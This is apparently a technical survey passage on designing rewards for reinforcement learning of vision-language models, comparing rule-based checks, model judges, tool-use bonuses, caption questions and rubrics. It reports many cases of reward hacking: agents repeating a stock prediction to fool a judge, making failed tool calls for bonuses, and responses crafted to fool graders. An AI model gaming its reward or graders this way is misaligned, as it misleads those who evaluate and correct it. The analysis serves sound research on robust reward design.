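In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the reasoning directly. At each turn, their agent describes the current state, reasons, predicts the next state and acts. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it might write that the box is to the right of the player and will be on the target after the move. The simulator supplies the true positions as text, and a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, checks the description and the prediction against them. Each can receive a reward of up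 to 0.5, compared with a typical reward of 10 for completing the task.

The researchers also changed credit assignment. Ordinary PPO passes a single final reward back through every token in the run. Their version first calculates an advantage for each turn, then passes it back through the tokens of that turn.

Across five kinds of task, including puzzles, navigation and controlling a robot arm, training with free-form reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score from 0.21 to 0.67. Requiring a description and a prediction, without checking them, raised it to 0.76. Adding the accuracy reward and turn-level advantages raised it to 0.82, so the required format contributed more than these two changes combined. During training, the accuracy reward alone consistently helped, while turn-level advantages alone gave substantial but inconsistent gains. The benefit also varied by model. In Sokoban,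 the two changes raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.63 to 0.92, but that of InternVL3-2B only from 0.36 to 0.39.

Some agents learned to exploit the judge. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid to reach a gift without falling into holes, agents late in training wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in many different situations. Wang and colleagues found this most often with turn-level advantages, which made the agents better at raising any reward, including a faulty one. The judge's instructions also contain loopholes. In Sokoban, the judge must pass any prediction if the box ends up on the target.

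As a remedy, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into a list of positions. A program compares this list with the true positions and calculates an F1 score, which falls when entries are wrong or missing. It also subtracts 0.1 when the agent repeats one of its most common sentences and the F1 score is below 0.7. This penalty may be too small, because a common sentence with an F1 score of 0.6 would earn 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 if the weight of 0.5 still applies.

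Rewards for each turn can also encourage delay. An agent earns as much from ten turns with accurate descriptions and predictions as from completing the task, so it could gain by taking longer unless the designer limits the number of turns or discounts later rewards.

### Paying the model to zoom in

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image before answering, which helps with details such as a distant street sign. If the reward depends only on the answer, they may stop zooming in. In *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang et al., 2025), the share of rollouts that used such tools fell from about 0.55 to 0 within 240 training steps. The model stopped using the tools before it had learned to use them well, because at first it answered less accurately with them than without them, and many questions did not require them.

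A flat bonus for each tool call counteracts this but also rewards zooming in on an empty patch of sky. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and only one rollout zoomed in. With GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the bonus. If the bonus requires a correct answer, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect. But when all eight answers are right, the conditional bonus reinforces zooming whether or not it was needed.

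Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, compared these rewards on three benchmarks of high-resolution images:

| Reward | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Flat bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus only for correct answers | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the flat bonus, it zoomed at a low, steady rate, so the bonus did not cause many pointless calls. The conditional bonus gradually increased zooming and gave the best accuracy, though only 0.8 to 3.0 points above the flat bonus.

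The much larger gap between no bonus and a flat bonus is hard to interpret. The untrained model scored 68.8% and 65.3% on the two HR-Bench tests, so training without a bonus made it much worse. Another model, trained on the same data to reason only in text, scored 75.4% on the 4K test without zooming. It scored only 60.8% on the 8K test, which suggests that zooming matters most for the largest images.

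Su and colleagues used a bonus that shrinks as the model uses the tools more. For a rollout that uses a tool, it is:

bonus = α × max(H − u, 0)

Here u is the share of that question's rollouts that use a tool, H is the target share, and α scales the bonus. With a target of 30%, the bonus is 0.175α when one of eight rollouts uses a tool and zero when three do. A separate penalty discourages too many tool calls in one response. Tool use fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80%. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 77.5%, compared with 75.0% without the bonus.

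The bonus can encourage useless tool calls, as happened in one variant trained without the fine-tuning examples in which the model recovers from a bad call. This model made calls that failed, ignored the error messages and answered by reasoning in text, which earned it both rewards. Its average accuracy was 72.9%, lower than without any bonus, though the missing examples may explain part of the difference.

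Later work casts doubt on the conditional bonus. In *FaithEyes* (2026), this bonus drove tool calls towards zero, because good calls earned nothing on questions that the model could not answer. Rewarding the share of calls that were helpful, regardless of the final answer, prevented this and, unlike a flat bonus, did not reward useless calls. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another exploit of a bonus tied to tool use, in which the agent often answered before using the tools.

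A correct answer does not show that the model used its tools well. *CodeV* (2025) reports that DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner can crop the wrong region and still answer correctly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that a simple bonus mainly changed how often models zoomed, but produced no lasting improvement on questions they could not answer without zooming.

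### Did the agent finish the task?

Even a reward for the final outcome requires a way to check that outcome. A script can inspect the saved file or the application's settings, or a judge model can evaluate screenshots.

*Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) tested screenshot judges on 1,260 tasks in macOS applications and found accuracy of up to 73%. If such a judge is wrong on 27% of successes and 27% of failures, the expected reward is still 0.46 higher for a success than for a failure, which is enough for learning if the errors are random. But if the agent succeeds in only 10% of its runs, 77% of the runs the judge passes are failures.

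Other judges do better. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a VLM judge's verdicts on 100 Windows tasks agreed closely with people's (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). It wrongly passed some runs because another window hid the true state of the screen, and wrongly failed others because the agent had closed or minimised the window that showed its success. An agent in training could learn to exploit the first error by leaving a window in the way.

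Some mistakes are also too small to notice in a screenshot. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. A script that reads the cells can detect this easily.

Scripts also make mistakes. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge chose the best of several runs on 159 problems, and the benchmark's scripts agreed with its choice 78.4% of the time. After people reviewed the 35 disagreements, the judge's measured accuracy rose to 92.8%, because the scripts had rejected valid solutions that differed from the expected one. The reviewers did not check the cases where the judge and the script agreed, though both could have been wrong.

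Scripts can also be too lenient. *Screen2Bench* (2026) tests for this by removing an action from a correct run, or changing the text it enters, and checking whether the script still accepts the altered run. Of 40 faulty tasks produced by a baseline method, 32 had scripts that accepted a wrong run. This count covers only faulty tasks, so it does not give an overall error rate. Designers could use the same test before training.

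A lenient script probably does more harm in training than a strict one, because an agent can learn the one route a strict script accepts, whereas a lenient script can teach it to stop before the task is finished. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving a VLM judge read-only access to the computer, so that it can open saved files and query databases as well as view the screen.

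### Rewards for robots

The same choice arises for robots, with video in place of screenshots. *Better Reward Models for Robots*, a DeepLearning.AI article, states that hand-written rewards take a lot of work but often train robots better than general VLM judges do. The article summarises *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), which did not test that comparison on a real robot. The study used rewards assigned by a person as its standard.

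In one study, researchers trained VLMs to watch a video of a robot and score its progress from 1 to 5. Most existing videos show successes, so they created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting them short. On a test set checked by people, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were off by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics. When the 4-billion-parameter version was trained without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

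They then trained a robot arm on two tasks with each kind of reward and tested it 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Moved a toy onto a towel (%) | Opened a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

The trained reward model closed 62% of the gap between Gemini and the person on the first task and 78% on the second. With only 20 trials, the remaining gap with the person could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the model's lead over Gemini on the first task, where it had ten successes to Gemini's two.

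The closest test of a programmed reward was in simulation, where software can check whether the robot has succeeded. Rewards from VLMs trained to predict progress worked almost as well as the programmed reward, while those from a VLM trained to predict only success or failure worked significantly worse. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Shang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, under 0.4, across 13 language reward models. Lee and colleagues' correlation may be stronger because they compared versions of a single model at different stages of training.

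## Which kind of reward works better, and how are the two combined?

Few experiments train the same VLM on the same prompts with a rule, a learned reward and a combination of the two. Zhang and colleagues ran one to test BaseReward, their reward model with a scoring head. The policy was Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and made one pass through the same data on visual search, charts and reasoning. All the prompts had reference answers, so the researchers could compare four rewards:

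- The rule gives 1 if the response exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- BaseReward gives its own score.
- The hybrid gives 1 for an exact match. Otherwise it gives BaseReward's score, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1.
- R1-Reward compares each response with the other seven and adds up the results.

These are some of the test scores, of which the last two columns measure conversation:

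| Reward | MathVista | Hallucination | MMStar | V* | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.8 | 43.1 | 54.7 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Rule | 63.1 | 46.3 | 55.7 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 51.4 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 45.4 | 56.3 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 47.5 | 56.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

The rule improved mathematics but made conversation worse than before training. BaseReward did the opposite. The hybrid was best or tied for best on eight of the nine measures in the full results, all except V*. Many of the gaps are about a point, which chance could explain, but the 7.6-point gap between the rule and BaseReward on WildVision is harder to attribute to chance. R1-Reward was slightly ahead of BaseReward on MathVista and on MMBench, a general test, although the paper states that BaseReward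 beat it on every benchmark.

The hybrid may have done well for two reasons. Exact matching rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, but BaseReward can still score them highly. The hybrid also provides a training signal when all eight responses fail the rule. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

With this formula, a persuasive wrong answer can receive almost as much reward as a right one. Suppose one of four responses matches the reference answer and BaseReward gives the three wrong ones scores of 3, 0 and −2. The rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.12, and the advantages are about +0.99, +0.86, −0.40 and −1.46. GRPO then reinforces the highest-scoring wrong answer nearly as strongly as the right one. Halving the learned part of the reward would lower that wrong answer's advantage to about +0.08. When all the responses are wrong, halving would make no difference, because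 GRPO's rescaling would cancel it.

### Choosing the grader by question

HARMO, the method in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025), avoids this weakness by grading each question with either a rule or a learned model. The rule grades every question with a definite answer, so a wrong answer to one of these gets no reward for being persuasive. The learned model grades only the open questions. Of the 21,192 training items, 16,192 have answers that a program can check, such as numbers, equations and multiple-choice letters. The other 5,000 ask for descriptions or free-form answers about documents and photographs.

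The researchers tried two graders for the open questions, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter reward model and a text-embedding model with only 22 million parameters. The embedding model turns the response and a reference response into vectors. The reward is their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This requires no preference data, but texts with similar vectors can disagree on the facts. For example, "Two bicycles stand outside the bakery" and "Three bicycles stand outside the bakery" probably have very similar vectors.

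The policy was again Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and each result is an average over three runs:

| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 |
| Reward model for all questions | 41.0 | 22.3 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| Rules and text similarity | 40.3 | 23.9 | 67.4 | 46.3 | 31.8 |
| Rules and reward model | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32.1 |
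| Rules, reward model and length penalty | 44.5 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 |

On the three mathematics benchmarks (the first three columns), the average was 42.3 with the reward model alone, 43.8 with rules and text similarity, and 45.1 with rules and the reward model. Switching to rules for the checkable questions added 2.7 points. The paper's reported gains of 16% in mathematics and 9.5% overall are relative to the starting scores and equal 6.3 and 3.7 percentage points.

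No run used only the rules and left out the open questions, so the experiment does not show whether grading those questions helped. All five benchmarks have definite answers, so they do not measure whether the model's descriptions improved.

Training with these rewards made responses shorter, often at the expense of correctness. The researchers responded with a penalty on wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group:

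penalty = min(max(L − length, 0), cap)

Here L is the length of that shortest correct answer. If the correct answers have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 40 tokens is penalized for being 80 tokens short, up to the cap, while a wrong answer of 150 tokens is not penalized. HARMO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its intended size relative to the other rewards.

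The penalty stopped responses from getting shorter, but it did not raise average accuracy, which stayed at 43.1 over all five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on MathVerse and fell by 1.8 on MATH-Vision. On the hardest questions, where every response in a group is wrong, there is no correct response to compare lengths with, so the penalty cannot prevent shortening.

### A judge that could not follow a maze

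Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, compared a judge with rule-based rewards for video generation. They trained Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, to show a ball rolling through a maze to a goal. The judge was a general VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored each video on whether it solved the maze. For the rule-based rewards, software tracked the ball and compared its path with the optimal one.

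One rule gave a reward of 1 only if every step was correct. A graded rule gave the share of the optimal path that the ball completed before its first mistake, so a ball that went wrong at the seventh of ten steps earned 0.6. The final reward gave a weight of 0.3 to the first rule, 0.5 to the graded rule, and 0.2 to keeping the maze unchanged. Without this last term, the generator could solve a maze by removing a wall.

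These are the results for ordinary grid mazes, in percent:

| Reward | Whole path correct | Reached the goal | Share of path correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
| VLM judge | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Graded and all-or-nothing rules | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

When trained with the judge's reward, the generator learned to show a ball moving along a wrong path. The judge gave a perfect score to one video with visible glitches and wrote that it had none.

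In the paper's table, the all-or-nothing rule alone raised the share of correct paths by 25 points, and adding the graded rule raised it by only 2.8 more. These results contradict the paper's claim that the all-or-nothing rule taught the model little because few videos match the whole path. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes. If so, the additional gain is two mazes.

The all-or-nothing rule probably worked because the fine-tuned model already solved a third of the mazes. If all the mazes were equally hard, only 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct path. Without the fine-tuning, the model solved no mazes even after training with the combined reward. Graded rules should matter more for tasks the model rarely completes.

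Rule-based rewards did not help on every task. On mazes with curved paths, the share of correct paths fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. On Sokoban puzzles, the share rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but a measure of how well the videos preserved the maze dropped from 94.1% to 73.0%. The generator may have been altering the puzzles despite the term meant to prevent this.

The result only partly applies to models that produce text. A judge of written answers doesn't have to follow a ball through 193 frames, and developers can give it a reference answer to compare with the response. In the maze experiment, the rules had access to the optimal path, while the judge had to work it out from the video, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the type of grader from the effect of the information it received. Still, the result suggests caution about any judge that must solve a visual problem unaided, such as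 counting the objects in a crowded photograph.

### GLM's reward system

A general-purpose VLM has to learn many tasks in one training run, and each task may need its own checks. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* gives an unusually detailed list, which this table simplifies:

| Task | Rule | Use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares numbers within a tolerance | May judge answers that are not numbers |
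| Physics and chemistry | Same as mathematics | Judges answers with units |
| Charts | Compares numbers within a tolerance, except years | Judges text that does not match exactly |
| Reading text in images | Edit distance | None |
| General and spatial questions | Exact match | Judges answers that do not match |
| Long documents; guessing where a photograph was taken | None | Compares the meaning with the reference answer |
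| Locating objects | Share of boxes with an IoU above a threshold | None |
| Operating a screen | Checks the action and the box | Judges answers to questions about the screen |
| Video | Exact match | Compares the meaning with the reference answer |

Whether two answers match depends on the task. In mathematics, "43" and "43.0" are the same number, so both should get full reward. If the task is to transcribe a label that reads "43", "43.0" has two characters that are not in the image, so the edit-distance rule gives it 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

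For general questions, the system tries an exact match first and uses a judge only if that fails. This reduces false negatives but not false positives. Suppose the exact match rejects 30% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the combination rejects only 3% of right answers. But it still accepts 10% of wrong ones, because every wrong answer reaches the judge. A policy can therefore exploit the judge as easily as it could without the rule.

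The program also has to find the final answer in the response. The developers first had a language model extract it, but this was unreliable with such varied questions, especially when a response was very long or repetitive. They then trained the policy to put its final answer between two special tokens. They avoided the usual LaTeX command for boxed answers because it is hard to parse when the answer is a complicated expression, such as a function call that operates a screen. In tasks without a checkable answer, a response that contains the special tokens gets a minimal reward.

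The developers also rewrote multiple-choice questions that had a unique answer as open-ended questions, to remove noise from guessing. Suppose a policy knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It is right 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40% of the time, so half of the responses that earn a reward are lucky guesses.

Finally, they recommend unit tests (small checks with known correct results) for each verifier. The tests should use the kinds of responses the policy produces in that task, and developers should refine the verifier when it fails one. For example, the vague answer "a correct number between 0 and 10" fooled an early judge, so it could become a permanent test case that must score 0. Such a test guards only against exploits that someone has already noticed.

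### How one weak verifier can affect other tasks

A reward for one task can also damage performance on others. In the GLM run where the policy exploited the verifier for multi-image questions, progress in science and mathematics stalled after about step 150, and scores fell on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D. The verifier for single-image questions was also weak, and the policy learned to raise that reward without becoming more accurate.

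All the tasks train the same parameters, so a trick that earns a reward in one task can spread to the others. GRPO can make this worse, because it rescales rewards so that a successful trick in an image question can produce as large an advantage as a correct proof. The developers found that useful skills spread too, since training on one kind of task often improved performance on another.

The experiment does not establish the developers' conclusion that any weak verifier can derail a run, because they report no matching run with the two verifiers repaired or the affected questions removed. Easy questions could also have caused part of the stall. In a pilot run, the policy's accuracy exceeded 90% on more than half the prompts after 200 steps, which left little to learn from them. But easy questions would not explain the drop in benchmark scores.

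A developer could test the explanation by resuming training from a saved checkpoint without the suspect tasks. If the science scores recovered, the weak verifiers would be the likely cause. Tracking the reward and an independent accuracy measure for each task would also reveal the problem earlier than tracking an overall average.

### What Qwen3-VL rewards

Other developers divide scoring between rules and models in a similar way. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Alibaba's text models, describes rules that check format and instruction following, a judge that scores responses against a reference answer when one is available, and a reward model trained on human preferences that scores the rest. STEP3-VL-10B (2026) also combines checkable and learned rewards.

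*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for the vision-language version of Qwen3. The first covers mathematics, code, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects, and uses only tasks that a rule or a code-execution tool can check. Unlike many recipes, it has no format reward. Each task's prompt specifies the format instead, so a small format term can't determine the update when all the answers are wrong. A separate penalty discourages answers in a different language from the prompt.

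The second stage adds captions, general questions and document reading. Rules check whether answers follow instructions about length, layout and content, and a large Qwen model judges the remaining qualities against a reference answer. The developers use rules because a policy can't easily exploit them, and a model judge because it accepts good answers with unusual wording.

This stage also targets mistakes from earlier training. For example, a model trained on many photographs of ordinary animals may answer "four" when asked to count the legs of an animal with five. The developers added counting questions with surprising answers, along with difficult clock faces, so that the model would lose reward for relying on what is usual. They also collected prompts that tend to cause repetition or mixed languages, because these faults were too rare in ordinary training for a penalty to have much effect.

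Qwen3-VL's training with image tools used three rewards. One judge checks the final answer, and another checks whether the model interpreted each tool's output correctly and reasoned coherently. In early experiments with only the rewards from these two judges, the policy tended to make a single tool call regardless of the task. The developers added a third reward, which compares the number of calls with a target that a 72-billion-parameter VLM estimated from the question's difficulty.

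This is more specific than a flat bonus for using a tool, but it still depends on the number of calls, not on whether they helped. If the target is three, a policy could find the answer with one call and then crop two irrelevant parts of the image. The target may also be wrong, since a better policy might need fewer calls than the estimating model predicted.

These reports show what developers settled on after building large models. They are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because the data, algorithm and base model differ between recipes.

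### Turning captions into questions

Captions have no single correct wording, but *CapRL* (2025) describes a way to check them indirectly. The policy writes a caption, and a language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward.

Suppose there are four questions about the street photograph: the number of bicycles, the colour of the nearest one, the type of shop and the weather. The caption "three bicycles outside a bakery, the nearest one red" answers the first three. If the language model picks at random from four options for the weather question, the expected reward is (3 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.81. The caption "a pleasant street scene" answers none of the questions, so its expected reward is about 0.25.

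The method filters out questions that a model could answer without the image, such as what shape a bicycle's wheels are. Because a caption has to serve several questions at once, the reward is harder to exploit than Vision-SR1's description reward, which a policy could earn by writing its guess at one answer into the description. The paper avoids learned reward models and judges on the grounds that policies can hack them.

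The questions have weaknesses too. A caption can mention a sleeping dog that isn't in the photograph without losing any reward, if no question depends on it. The reward also favours long captions, since an extra detail may answer a question and usually doesn't lower the reward.

It can even encourage guessing. Suppose a sign is too blurred to read, and the policy's best guess is right 40% of the time. If the caption states the guess, the language model will answer a question about the sign correctly 40% of the time. If the caption describes the sign as unreadable, the language model has to guess among four options and is right only 25% of the time. Adding "the caption does not say" as an option, and giving it a small reward, would reduce this incentive.

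*CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video captions and reverses it to train image generators. There, a VLM sees only the generated image and answers questions about what the prompt requested. The method keeps only questions that another model answers correctly with the prompt and incorrectly without it. Training with this reward improved how well two versions of the FLUX image generator followed instructions. The reward does not penalize faults that no question covers, such as an extra arm on a person whose clothes match the prompt.

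### Grading item by item

Many visual questions have a definite answer but also require observations and reasoning that are worth rewarding. A rubric lists the answer and these steps as separate criteria. Suppose a photograph shows three bicycles, one without a front wheel, and the question is how many people could ride away on them. The rubric could require the answer 2 and also give credit for counting three bicycles and noticing the missing wheel.

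Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, choose a grading method for each criterion instead of each question:

- If the criterion has a definite value, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model never sees the target, because it might copy it.
- If the criterion needs interpretation, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

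Neither model receives the image. This is meant to keep a grader from working out the answer itself and then crediting a response that never gave it, but it also means the judge cannot check details that the written reference omits.

The rubric separates essential criteria from additional ones. If a response fails an essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its whole reward is 0. The policy therefore can't make up for a wrong answer by mentioning many true details.

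The method also stretches each criterion's scores within a group before adding them up. Transcriptions with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9, so without the stretching, the transcription criterion would barely affect the total. GRPO's rescaling would not solve this, because it applies only to the total.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets, once with answer checking and once with rubrics. The average over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. Answer checking raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, and rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, an advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points. Rubrics did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. With one dataset, they raised a counting score from 87.3 to 93.2, and with another, they lowered a mathematics score from 80.0 to 76.4.

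All the scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. They also changed several things at once in the rubric runs, including the criteria, the stretching and the rule for essential criteria, so the gain may not come from the rubrics themselves. However, performance with answer checking often levelled off or declined during training, while the rubric runs usually kept improving for longer.

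The most useful result for reward design is a test of the grader, a language model that the researchers had trained for the purpose. They wrote 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often it gave credit that they did not deserve. This table leaves out the fourth kind, irrelevant responses, which rarely passed:

| Version of the grader | Ordinary responses: correct grades (%) | No final answer: wrongly credited (%) | Plausible but wrong: wrongly credited (%) | Designed to fool the grader: wrongly credited (%) |
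|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Grader sees the target | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program to compare values | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The version without the program was slightly more accurate than the others on ordinary responses, but it gave more undeserved credit than the full method to every kind of bad response. Testing the graders only on ordinary responses would therefore have given no reason to prefer the full method. The differences are small for 250 responses of each kind, but a policy that finds one of these grading errors can exploit it thousands of times.

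Even the full method credited 18% of the responses designed to fool it. It also credited 11.5% of those with no final answer, some of which mention the right value several times in their reasoning without choosing it. An uncertain policy could learn to discuss every candidate answer without choosing one. Other large models wrote the rubrics, so a response earns no reward for meeting a criterion those models omitted. The medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues also showed that a rubric that mostly rewards including content can make answers longer and less accurate.

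### Matching the reward to the task

A reasonable order is to use a rule where one can measure what matters, a judge with a reference answer where the wording varies, and a learned reward model where no reference can settle the question. The table applies this to common tasks, with a weakness to test for in each:

| Task | Reward to try first | Weakness to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, calculations and chart values | Number matching | Lucky guesses |
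| Transcription | Edit distance | A wrong digit in an important number |
| Locating objects | IoU, with a penalty for surplus boxes | Boxes for absent objects |
| Short answers with several wordings | Exact match, then a judge with a reference answer | Vague answers that fit any reference |
| Detailed captions | Questions for a model that cannot see the image | Invented details that no question covers |
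| Questions that need several observations | Rubric with essential criteria | Answers that mention everything |
| Conversation and style | Learned reward model | Length and a confident tone |

The evidence is strongest for the first and last rows. Adding rules to a reward model improved mathematics performance in both BaseReward's and HARMO's experiments, and using rules alone made conversation performance worse in BaseReward's. Both experiments used the same 3-billion-parameter VLM, so a larger model or one from another family might benefit less. The advice on short answers is based mainly on what GLM's and Qwen's developers chose to do. For captions, the choice of reward also depends on the caption's purpose. A caption for a blind reader should indicate when a sign is unreadable, and a reward based only on answering questions would discourage that.

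## Is the reward really the hardest part?

Calling the reward the hardest part of training can mean that it costs the most, that mistakes in it do the most damage, or that it is the most difficult part to get right.

The claim about cost is the weakest. Even checking answers with a model doesn't have to take much computing power. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists one method that added 6% to the time per training step and another that added 25.7% to total training time. Reference answers and human preferences can be far more expensive, but they are also data, so their cost could be counted as part of the cost of data.

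The reward and the data are harder to compare because they overlap. A wrong stored answer is a fault in the data, but it also gives the policy a wrong reward. Below, "reward" means the scoring procedure, and "data" means the prompts and stored answers.

### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising evidence against the claim comes from text-only mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of problems. Accuracy then rose by these amounts:

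| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random achieved about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But the result depended on the model family. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards.

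Much of the gain seems to come from something the Qwen model already did. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code, and those responses were right roughly twice as often as the others. The share of responses with code rose above 90% during training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

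A coin-toss reward gives every response an average advantage of zero, so it should not favour any habit. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. If clipping removes any gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20%, a token with probability 0.01 gains nothing from rising above 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already does often. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

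Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculation problems instead. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverting the correct rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers.

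Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's responses are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the result depended sharply on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

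In this setting, the starting model evidently matters at least as much as the reward, but the reward still matters for new problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Wrong labels on images

The closest test with VLMs gave a different result. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, trained four VLMs to click on described screen items, using 500 examples. They replaced some of the correct boxes with random boxes elsewhere on the screen. These are the accuracies on 500 other examples, in percent:

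| Starting model | Before training | All labels wrong | Half wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 75.4 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6 | 49.2 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 82.2 |

When every label was wrong, three of the models barely changed, and even the weakest gained only 13% as much as it did with correct labels. So wrong rewards did not produce the large gains on this task that they did in mathematics.

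The wrong labels did little harm because a random box is hard to exploit. If all the rollouts click the right item, they all miss the wrong box, earn the same reward and produce no update. But in a pet-breed naming task, where a wrong label is another breed, training on wrong labels alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.2% to 54.7%.

Xu and colleagues also changed the algorithm to encourage varied responses early in training and confident ones later. With half the labels wrong, this raised accuracy by 8.6 points for Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it by 7.6 for Qwen2-VL-2B, so testing either model alone would have been misleading about the algorithm's value. In text-only experiments, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on wrong labels, while clean labels clearly helped.

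### Same reward, different data

VLM-R1's detection experiments allow a rough comparison of the effects of data and reward. Replacing the faulty reward raised mAP on COCO from 11.8 to 21.1. Shen and colleagues also compared two training sets, presumably with the improved reward. The model reached 21.1 after training on D³, a set of images with detailed descriptions, but only 12.6 after training on COCO's own images. The model scored 14.2 before training, so either the faulty reward or the COCO training images were enough to lower its score.

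Changing the data made a difference of 8.5 points, and changing the reward made a difference of 9.3. Using a 32-billion-parameter model instead of the 3-billion one added only 1.9. Shen and colleagues suggest that D³'s full-sentence descriptions force the model to reason more than COCO's one-word categories do. But these differences depend on how bad the worse option was in each case. A bad enough dataset would have made the data look more important than the reward.

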